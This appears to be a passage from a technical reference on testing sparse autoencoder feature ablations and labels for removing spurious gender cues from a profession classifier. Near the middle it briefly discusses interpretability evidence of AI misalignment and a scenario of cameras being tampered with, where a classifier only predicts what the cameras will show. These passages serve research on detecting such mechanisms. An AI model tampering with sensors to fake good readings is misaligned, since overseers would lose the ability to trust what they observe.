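*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeroing whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks did more damage than replacing them with averages. It attributes the difference to later layers receiving activations unlike any they normally see. This is less of a concern for most SAE features, which are already zero on nearly every token, than for the few that are almost always active.

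Inserting a value from another input has its own risk. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can make neurons influence the output when they don't in a normal run. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds that such effects are almost unavoidable and are real facts about how networks work. Under either view, repeating the measurement with a second replacement value is a practical check. If zeroing a feature has no effect but inserting a high strength changes the answer, the classifier can respond to the feature but may not have relied on it for that biography.

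### Other features carry the same signal

Suppose two gender features each add 3 to a woman's score and everything else adds −1. The score is 5, and the classifier predicts "nurse". Ablating either feature lowers the score to 2, but the prediction stays the same. Ablating both lowers it to −1, and the prediction becomes "professor". The probability of "nurse" falls by 0.11 after either single ablation but by 0.72 after both. A developer who tested the features one at a time and counted changed predictions would conclude that neither mattered.

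In this example, neither feature changes when the other is ablated, and their effects on the score add up exactly (3 + 3 = 6). The misleading result comes from looking at answers instead of scores. In a deeper network, ablating one feature may hardly change even the score, for instance if a later layer can detect a woman from either feature alone.

Single features often have small effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight features in a classifier of aircraft photographs. Suppressing any one of them across the whole image changed no predictions.

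Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, so their labels are about as certain as labels can be. They zeroed each feature where it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, counting each combination of model and SAE separately, the score dropped significantly more than when they zeroed random features of similar strength.

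Most of these effects were small. In Gemma-2-2B with one set of SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But early-layer ablations disrupted the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as late-layer ablations did. So a correctly labelled early feature can seem unimportant if the researcher checks only the final score for its word.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word could still be read from the same layer after the ablation. They counted a feature as locally redundant if the word's average rank among the model's predictions no more than doubled, and they treated ranks up to 5 leniently.

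| Model | SAEs | Locally redundant features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 97.7% |

They conclude that a feature's causal role depends on how its SAE was trained. The two Gemma-3-1B rows support this best, because both use the same language model. LlamaScope's high figure could also come from its different language model. The ablation leaves both the other features and the SAE's error term in place, so the measure can't distinguish a signal in one from a signal in the other.

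Ablating features together can reveal signals that single ablations miss. Hoang and colleagues selected nine features that were active on a task in which the prompt assigns labels to groups of words. Ablating all nine lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead ablated 20 other sets of nine features, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly as the original nine, accuracy averaged 93.6%. These sets are a much better control than features that are mostly inactive. But they don't report the accuracy after ablating each of the original nine separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much those features overlapped.

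*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained probes to recognise actions in videos, then ablated the features with the largest weights without retraining the probes. With a standard SAE, ablating the top 50 features lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while ablating 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. With an SAE trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame, ablating the top ten lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. The number of features that must be ablated together to lower accuracy substantially therefore depends on the SAE.

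Ablating several features together can also miss part of the signal. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied GPT-2's features for people's names in a task where the model must name the recipient of an object. Ablating one feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 in prompts containing the name that feature responds to most, and had almost no effect in other prompts. Even with fifteen features ablated together, the model was right on 98% of prompts. The paper attributes this to other routes through the network. Another possible explanation is that only a few of the fifteen were active on any given prompt, since each responds most to a particular name.

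When features pass a signal along a chain, as the embedding features and later features in the SHIFT experiment probably did, ablating each one alone has a large effect, and ablating them together has a smaller effect than the sum of the single effects. Kendiukhov (2025) found this for all 20 pairs of related features tested in a model of gene activity. A companion paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), extended the test to eight groups of three features and reports that their effects overlapped more than those of pairs. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects therefore helps distinguish backup features from links in a chain, provided that the researcher measures the effects with the score and not the number of changed answers.

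### The signal survives outside the SAE's features

Ablating every gender feature in an SAE doesn't remove any gender information carried by the error term $\epsilon(x)$. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. The error therefore contains regular structure that a classifier might use, though the result doesn't show that this structure includes gender information.

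The problem may be worse for specialised texts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that, on clinical text, general-purpose SAEs left more linearly predictable structure in their errors than SAEs trained on such text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) addresses such gaps by training a second SAE on what the first one missed in a given field. Doing this for biographies could let the reader judge signals that were previously hidden.

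If the head reads the SAE's layer, a developer can measure the leftover signal directly. The contribution of the error to the difference in score between women and men is

$$w \cdot \left(\bar\epsilon_{\text{women}} - \bar\epsilon_{\text{men}}\right),$$

where each average covers people in the same profession. If this is 1.5 and the gender features contribute 2.0, ablating all of them removes only 57% of the gap.

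For a classifier further down the network, the ablation can be run with or without the SAE's error. Hoang and colleagues did both, for different purposes. To measure task accuracy, they restored the error after removing the features, so any signal in the error could still reach the output. To compare effects across contexts, they left the error out of both runs. If a gender feature has a much larger effect without the error, the error probably carries a signal that compensates when the feature is removed, though leaving out the error also changes the model.

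**A retrained head** can start using whatever signal remains. It might do this even when the intended signal is enough for a perfect score, because using both makes the difficult examples easier to separate. Suppose the hardest biographies have a profession signal of ±0.3 and a leftover gender signal of ±0.2. On the ambiguous set, the two always agree. A head that uses only profession separates these biographies from its decision boundary by 0.3. A head that uses both can increase this to

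$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.36.$$

Many training methods favour the wider margin, so the new head would give gender two thirds of the weight it gives profession and still classify these male nurses correctly. But if the leftover gender signal were ±0.4, the same calculation would give gender the larger weight, and the head would misclassify them. SHIFT's good results after retraining suggest that the leftover gender signal was weak compared with the profession signal.

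Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a general version of this argument in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They also tested it on adversarial removal, which trains a classifier while penalising it if a second classifier can recover the unwanted concept from its representations. On a task about whether two sentences contradict each other, adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation words such as "never" but did not eliminate it. On two datasets of tweets, it barely reduced reliance on the author's gender or race.

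A probe can show whether gender is still readable after an ablation, but the result depends on the probe's training data. If 80% of biographies are of female nurses or male professors, a probe can guess gender with 80% accuracy from the profession signal alone. Kumar and colleagues saw this kind of limit in their experiments. The probe should therefore be trained and tested on a balanced set or within one profession. Even then, only the group accuracies can show whether the head uses gender.

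### Removal damages the intended signal

An ablation can lower accuracy even if the classifier never used the spurious signal, because the removed direction may contain part of the intended signal. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with profession and gender. Suppose each biography has two coordinates, $p$ for profession (positive for nurses) and $g$ for gender (positive for women), and a fair classifier uses only the sign of $p$.

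Now someone trains a probe to find the gender direction. Because most nurses in its training data are women, the probe also gives some weight to profession, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out this direction changes the profession coordinate to

$$p' = 0.64\,p - 0.48\,g.$$

A nurse with $p = 0.5$ now scores −0.16 if female ($g = 1$) and 0.80 if male ($g = -1$), so the classifier labels the woman a professor. The classifier was fair before, and the attempt to remove gender made it depend on gender.

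To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with one value of the unwanted concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. They then repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and projected out the probe's direction, the procedure that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. A perfect removal would have left these classifiers unaffected, but accuracy on the contradiction task fell to chance level whenever the concept was correlated with the answer in the probe's data. On the two tweet datasets, it fell below 60%.

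Stopping early doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted signal was sentence length. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing the length altered the predicted probability by about 25 points in one setting, more than before the removal.

These results weaken the inference in *Amnesic Probing* that BERT used part-of-speech information because removing it caused a large drop in accuracy. The removal may have taken other information too. Elazar and colleagues removed random directions as a control, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since random directions are less likely than the part-of-speech directions to overlap with what the model needs. The problem matters less for the case where accuracy hardly changed.

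SHIFT doesn't use probes to choose its directions, but an SAE feature can also point partly along the intended signal, as in the midwife example. Kumar and colleagues' check is easy to adapt. A developer can train a head on only female nurses and female professors, ablate the supposed gender features, and see whether accuracy falls. Since gender doesn't vary in this set, a drop would mean that the features carried useful information about profession or that the ablation disturbed the model in some other way.

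They also propose a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier with a clean one on the groups where the spurious signal points to the wrong answer:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{classifier}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}\right|.$$

With the oracle from the SHIFT experiment as the clean classifier, the original Pythia classifier scores 0.74. SHIFT lowers the score to 0.10, and retraining lowers it further to 0.03. But damage to the profession signal also raises the score, so the score can't replace the test on women alone.

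**Features that cancel each other** can cause another kind of damage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a construction in which an SAE represents a vector $a\mathbf{v}$ with two features that have small components along $\mathbf{v}$ and large, opposite components perpendicular to it. If each feature's component along $\mathbf{v}$ is only 0.2, both need a strength of $2.5a$, and their perpendicular components cancel.

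| Features removed | Squared error | Part of the error at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | $6.25\,a^2$ | $6\,a^2$ |
| Both | $a^2$ | 0 |

Removing one feature does more than six times as much damage as removing both, and nearly all of it lies in a direction that was absent from the original vector. If the classifier is sensitive to that direction, the ablation will have a large effect that is weak evidence about the signal in $\mathbf{v}$. This constructed case doesn't show how often trained SAEs contain such pairs. But the paper also proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct the same data perfectly, including pairs of SAEs whose active features have almost no directions in common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a single feature's effect belongs to the language model and not to one way of dividing up its activations.

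A second SAE, trained on the same layer from different random starting weights, can help test this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a method for image models that matches each feature with one from the second SAE, ablates each in turn, and compares the changes in the model's output. Since the second SAE may have split the feature, the method also tries to reproduce the ablation with a weighted combination of several features. If the second SAE produced a similar change on the same biographies for the "maiden names" feature, the effect would be less likely to come from a peculiarity of the first SAE.

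## Which should be trusted when they disagree?

An ablation is better evidence than a label about whether the classifier depends on a direction in its activations. But it doesn't show what the direction represents, and the developer needs to know that to decide whether the classifier should use the direction for the task.

### The case for measured effects

A label can only predict whether the nurse classifier uses its "née" feature. Most labels are based on a feature's activity, which can be a poor guide to its effect. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that compares activations with outputs ranked one feature first among 39, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example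 afterwards to make the point, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Other people can also check a measured effect more easily. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals has to rest at least partly on behaviour. For example, malign-looking internal reasoning could suffice as evidence if the malign parts also predicted what the AI system did. The same reasoning applies to biographies, although the stakes are lower. Two people who disagree about a feature's label can only compare their own readings, but either of them can rerun an ablation.

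### The case for labels

An effect size doesn't show whether a model should use a feature for a task. In the earlier invented example, the "née" and "RN" features contributed almost equally to the gap between nurses and professors, and only their labels gave a reason to treat them differently.

A balanced set would help, but may not exist. Marks and colleagues mention tasks where each class's examples come from a different source. If every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another, no one can use the collection to separate signs of illness from signs of the hospital. They also mention language models trained on human approval. If the training questions are easy enough for people to grade correctly, approval and good behaviour predict the reward equally well.

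Even a good balanced set covers only the groups that someone listed. A person reading through features may notice one for the page layout of a particular hospital's website, which nobody would have thought to make into a group.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Suppose one nurse classifier uses only profession and another uses only gender. Both get every biography in the ambiguous set right. Marks calls two classifiers behaviourally identical on a set of inputs $D$ if

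$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D.$$

Marks poses the problem of working out which of two classifiers will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs. The developer may look at the classifiers' internal activations but has no labelled examples on which they disagree. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of this problem. He thinks having only one classifier made the biography experiment harder, because there was no good classifier to compare it with.

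Ablation can distinguish the two classifiers even on the ambiguous set, because zeroing the gender features would change the second classifier's answers but not the first's. This shows only that the classifiers depend on different directions. Deciding which classifier is the good one requires knowing which directions represent gender, and without balanced data that knowledge has to come from the feature labels.

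The labels may depend on data in which the signals don't always occur together. One reader objected that SHIFT's labels came from general web text, which includes male nurses. Marks replied that the pronoun features would have been just as recognisable from the ambiguous biographies. Strictly, those biographies can't rule out a feature that is active on "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but he considered that hypothesis far-fetched. He conceded that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss for subtler behaviour in larger models.

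He also expects labels to fail in some important cases. For example, one classifier might detect whether a statement is true, and another whether well-informed people would believe it. The two would agree on every statement people can check. Their features would probably be active on the same texts and promote the same words, so a reader couldn't tell which feature meant "true" and which meant "believed to be true".

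Marks is more hopeful about a vault whose cameras someone might tamper with. A classifier that only predicts what the cameras will show has to depend on information about cameras, which a reader could recognise as suspicious. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, discusses a similar hope that tampering is conceptually distinct from the normal reason for good sensor readings.

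In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that interpretability is most likely to be useful where a structural obstacle limits the available data or the ability to judge behaviour. A sceptic asked him whether such obstacles arise in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into creating the missing data. For nurses and professors, I think the sceptic is right. Searching 18,000 biographies for 180 male nurses is tedious but possible, and the result is more reliable than a list of labels. The X-ray example is different because someone would have to obtain new images from both hospitals.

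### Judged irrelevant, but removing it changes nothing

The ablation should be trusted in this case if it could have detected an effect, which requires the feature to be active on the biographies. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that a feature's activating examples don't show how reliably it activates on similar texts. A "née" feature might miss half of the biographies that contain the word.

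The sample also has to be large enough. If the ablation changes none of 180 predictions, the true share could still be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence. Next, the developer should ablate all the known gender features together, in case some compensate when others are removed, and check the model's scores as well as its answers.

If the joint ablation has no effect either, there is no reason to remove the feature from the current classifier, and the developer should drop the claim that the classifier relies on gender through these features. If the developer retrains the head, though, the new head may use a gender signal that the old one did not. In that case, it makes sense to ablate the feature before retraining and compare the group accuracies with those of a head retrained without the ablation.

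### Judged irrelevant, but removing it hurts every group

A feature that carried only gender would push the model towards the wrong answer for female professors and male nurses, so removing it shouldn't lower accuracy on both groups. If removing a feature does lower both, the feature probably carries information about profession too, or the ablation is damaging the model in some other way.

How the loss arose depends on the type of ablation. A feature's strength is never negative, so if the head reads it directly, it pushes the prediction for every biography towards the same profession. Zeroing that one feature therefore can't worsen predictions for both nurses and professors, but replacing it with its average can, as in this invented example.

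| | Feature's contribution to the score | Change when replaced by its average, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Male nurses | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Female professors | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Male professors | 0.0 | +0.6 |

The feature is five times as strong on nurses as on professors, and every change in the last column is towards the wrong answer. A reader might well call it a gender feature, though, because it is also twice as strong on women as on men.

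Here the developer should trust the measurement over the relevance judgment and not ablate the feature yet. The next step is to repeat the ablation on women only, where gender can't help the model predict, and then to ablate the feature only at certain tokens, such as pronouns. If the narrower ablation removes the gender signal without the damage, the developer should use it.

There are two exceptions. Retraining the head may restore the accuracy, in which case the earlier loss doesn't matter. The developer may also be forbidden, for example by law, to use the information at all, and then the feature has to be removed and the loss in accuracy accepted.

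### Judged relevant, but removing it helps the worst group

Suppose a reader keeps a "nursing" feature, but zeroing it raises accuracy for female professors, the worst group. The feature must have been pushing some of their biographies towards "nurse". It may respond to women's first names as well as to nursing, or it may respond correctly to nursing in the biographies of nursing professors, most of whom are women. Alternatively, the classifier's cut-off may be too low, in which case lowering scores in almost any way would help professors.

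To test the first explanation, the developer can change the gender in the professors' biographies. The feature's strength should fall if it responds to gender. To test the third, the developer can keep the feature and subtract its average contribution from every score. If female professors gain as much as they did when the feature was removed, the cut-off is the problem.

Ablating the feature is justified only if it responds to gender, and the ablation should preferably be restricted to the tokens that reveal gender. If the feature detects real nursing content, the label is right, and the classifier needs more biographies of nursing professors in its training data. If the cut-off is wrong, the developer should move it.

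### Label unclear, but the effect is large

Neither kind of evidence settles this case. The classifier clearly depends on the direction, but nobody knows whether it should.

Better labelling may help. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and tests them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature. If the tentative label is "academic awards", sentences about sports awards would be a good test. The developer can also repeat the ablation with a second SAE. The method in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* suits this case because it judges the match relative to the size of the first effect and excludes features with almost no effect.

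With a balanced set, the developer can decide whether to ablate the feature without a label for it. If ablation raises accuracy on female professors, lowers it on female nurses and leaves it unchanged for men in both professions, the feature works as a gender signal in this classifier, whatever else it responds to. Ablating it is then reasonable if the pattern also holds on new biographies.

Without a balanced set, the developer should leave the feature in place and report it as an unexplained dependence. If mistakes would have serious consequences, that dependence may be a good reason not to use the classifier.

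### When the same cue is acceptable in one place and not in another

In a hypothetical archive with equal numbers of nurses and professors, 90% of the nurses and half of the professors are women. The text gives a profession signal of +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that ignores gender is right 84.1% of the time for every combination of profession and gender. A classifier that also uses gender, weighted to maximise overall accuracy, is right more often on average.

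| | Share of the archive | Gender ignored | Gender used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| Male nurses | 5% | 84.1% | 57.7% |
| Female professors | 25% | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Male professors | 25% | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| Overall | 100% | 84.1% | 86.6% |

A librarian who wants readers to find the right pages might accept this tradeoff, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. A company that sends nursing job offers to everyone classified as a nurse has good reason to reject it, because more than 40% of male nurses would get none.

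The librarian and the company could agree on the feature's label and on every number in the table and still disagree about whose errors matter, which further ablations wouldn't settle. Anyone who calls a feature "irrelevant" should therefore state the intended use. One language model can serve both, since the company can ablate the gender features for its own classification head and leave them in place for the librarian's.

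### How much evidence is enough?

**A fair control** compares the chosen features with others that are about equally active and come from the same circuit. The developer ablates many such sets of the same size and counts how many improve worst-group accuracy at least as much as the chosen set does. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}.$$

The $p$-value is the chance that the chosen set would rank so high if it were just another random draw. With 20 control sets, as Hoang and colleagues used, $p$ can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. With 99 sets, it can be as low as 0.01. If a reader has rejected most of the circuit, as in the SHIFT experiment, the chosen and control sets largely overlap, so the comparison tests only the few features they don't share.

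The final test should use biographies that played no part in choosing the features. Guo and colleagues split their prompts this way, using 7,063 for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. Reserving a whole group, such as male nurses who work in schools, also helps to show whether the improvement extends to people the developer hadn't considered.

**An interval for worst-group accuracy** must account for the possibility that any of the groups is the worst. One way is to compute an interval for each of the four groups at 98.75% confidence instead of 95%, then take the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. The result is an interval for the worst group with at least about 95% confidence. With 180 biographies per group and measured accuracies of 76%, 78%, 80% and 84%, this interval runs from 68% to 84%.

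Comparing predictions on the same biographies before and after an ablation gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. Suppose the ablation corrects 30 predictions on 180 male nurses and makes 6 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 73.3%. The 95% interval for the gain is 13.3 ± 6.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different people would widen it to ± 9.6 points.

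Testing many features produces false alarms. If none of 67 features had any effect and a developer tested each at the 5% level, an average of three or four would appear significant by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 67. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that appear significant.

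*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to control the false discovery rate. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that relates to the other features as the original does but has no information of its own about the answer. The method keeps the features that are more informative than their copies. In a sentiment task, it kept 129 of 512 candidates at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false. But the method tests how features relate to the answer and doesn't ablate them, so a feature can pass even if the classifier doesn't use it.

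### Testing until the evidence is clear

Interpretability researchers often check their results as they come in and stop when the effect seems clear, which invalidates ordinary significance tests. If someone checks ten times at regular intervals and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 19% instead of 5%.

Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets, as *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference* explains. Each bet is priced to be fair if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large profit is evidence against that hypothesis. The running total, $E_n$, is called an e-process. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time (*Asymptotic e-processes*, 2026). The researcher can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis whenever $E_n$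 reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, cite a proof that every sequential test with error rate $\alpha$ is equivalent to such a rule.

In a simple version, the researcher ablates the "née" feature and an equally active control feature in each biography, and records a win if ablating "née" changes the score more and a loss if ablating the control does. The hypothesis under test is that wins occur at most half the time. The researcher starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 after each win and by 0.6 after each loss. If wins and losses are equally likely, the expected multiplier is 1. After 14 wins in 20 biographies, the total is 5.2, so the researcher should continue, whereas 16 wins would bring it to 28, which is enough to stop.

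Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, builds an e-process for each feature from paired ablations. To control the false discovery rate, Khera uses a procedure called e-BH, which accepts the $k$ features with the highest totals for the largest $k$ such that

$$E_{(k)} \geq \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidates and $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest total. The guarantee holds even if the features depend on each other, which is useful because gender features usually do.

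When GPT-2 was tested on naming the recipient of an object, six of 89 candidates passed at a 5% rate. The formula implies that each of the six had a total of at least 297. Winnings grow exponentially, so this requirement is less severe than it sounds. A feature that wins 80% of the bets in the simple version reaches 20 after about 18 biographies and 297 after about 34.

Five of the six features had published interpretations that directly fit the task. For the sixth, a developer would have to investigate a large effect without a helpful label. Knockoffs found none of the six on the same data. The 83 features that failed may still matter to the model, since they could have backups or small effects. In Khera's tests on artificial data, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs but was less likely to detect features with smaller effects.

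Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends from the average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

on each side, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. With 180 biographies and $\delta = 0.05$, this is ± 20 points. The corresponding formula for a sample size fixed in advance gives ± 10.

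Intervals built from bets can be much narrower than those from the simple formula when the scores vary little. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a group of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 recovered about 97% of a behaviour. The betting method needed 102 prompts to show that the true figure was at least 90%, and the simple formula needed 1,875. The difference would be smaller for a group accuracy near 60%, because right-or-wrong scores vary much more at that level.

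Asiaee also asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions their figure covers. One simplified version of a digit-reading network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 55.9%. A report on a feature should say whether the ablation replaced the feature's value with zero, an average or the value from another biography.

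A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that have already caused failures, as long as the results are reweighted to represent the original mix. This saved little work in Asiaee's tests, and it took more trials to confirm a borderline level of agreement. The median was 3,800 trials when sampling was adjusted based on earlier failures and 1,217 with plain random sampling.

Asiaee acknowledges that these intervals don't show whether a researcher has chosen the right measure. A developer can know the effect of the "née" feature to within a point and still be wrong about whether it represents gender.

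### A protocol

The following steps are this reference's synthesis. No study cited here has tested them as a whole.

1. Describe where the classifier will run and decide which properties it may use there, before looking at any features.
2. Collect a balanced set or gender-swapped pairs if at all possible. Use one part to investigate features and reserve the rest for the final test.
3. Estimate the features' effects, then ablate those with the largest estimates and a random sample of the others.
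4. Have at least two people label the features without seeing the direction or size of the effects. Let them answer "unclear".
5. Ablate all the features judged irrelevant together, once with zeros and once with averages. Compare the result with matched random sets from the same circuit.
6. Where labels and effects disagree, make the extra measurement for that case before deciding whether to ablate. Leave unclear features in place unless the group accuracies show what they do.
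7. If the head needs retraining, retrain it after the ablation and measure every group again.
8. Run the final test once on the reserved biographies. Report each group's accuracy with an interval, and list the influential features that nobody could label.

If step 2 is impossible, the developer can still follow the other steps on the ambiguous set, but should describe the choice of features as a judgment that no test has confirmed.
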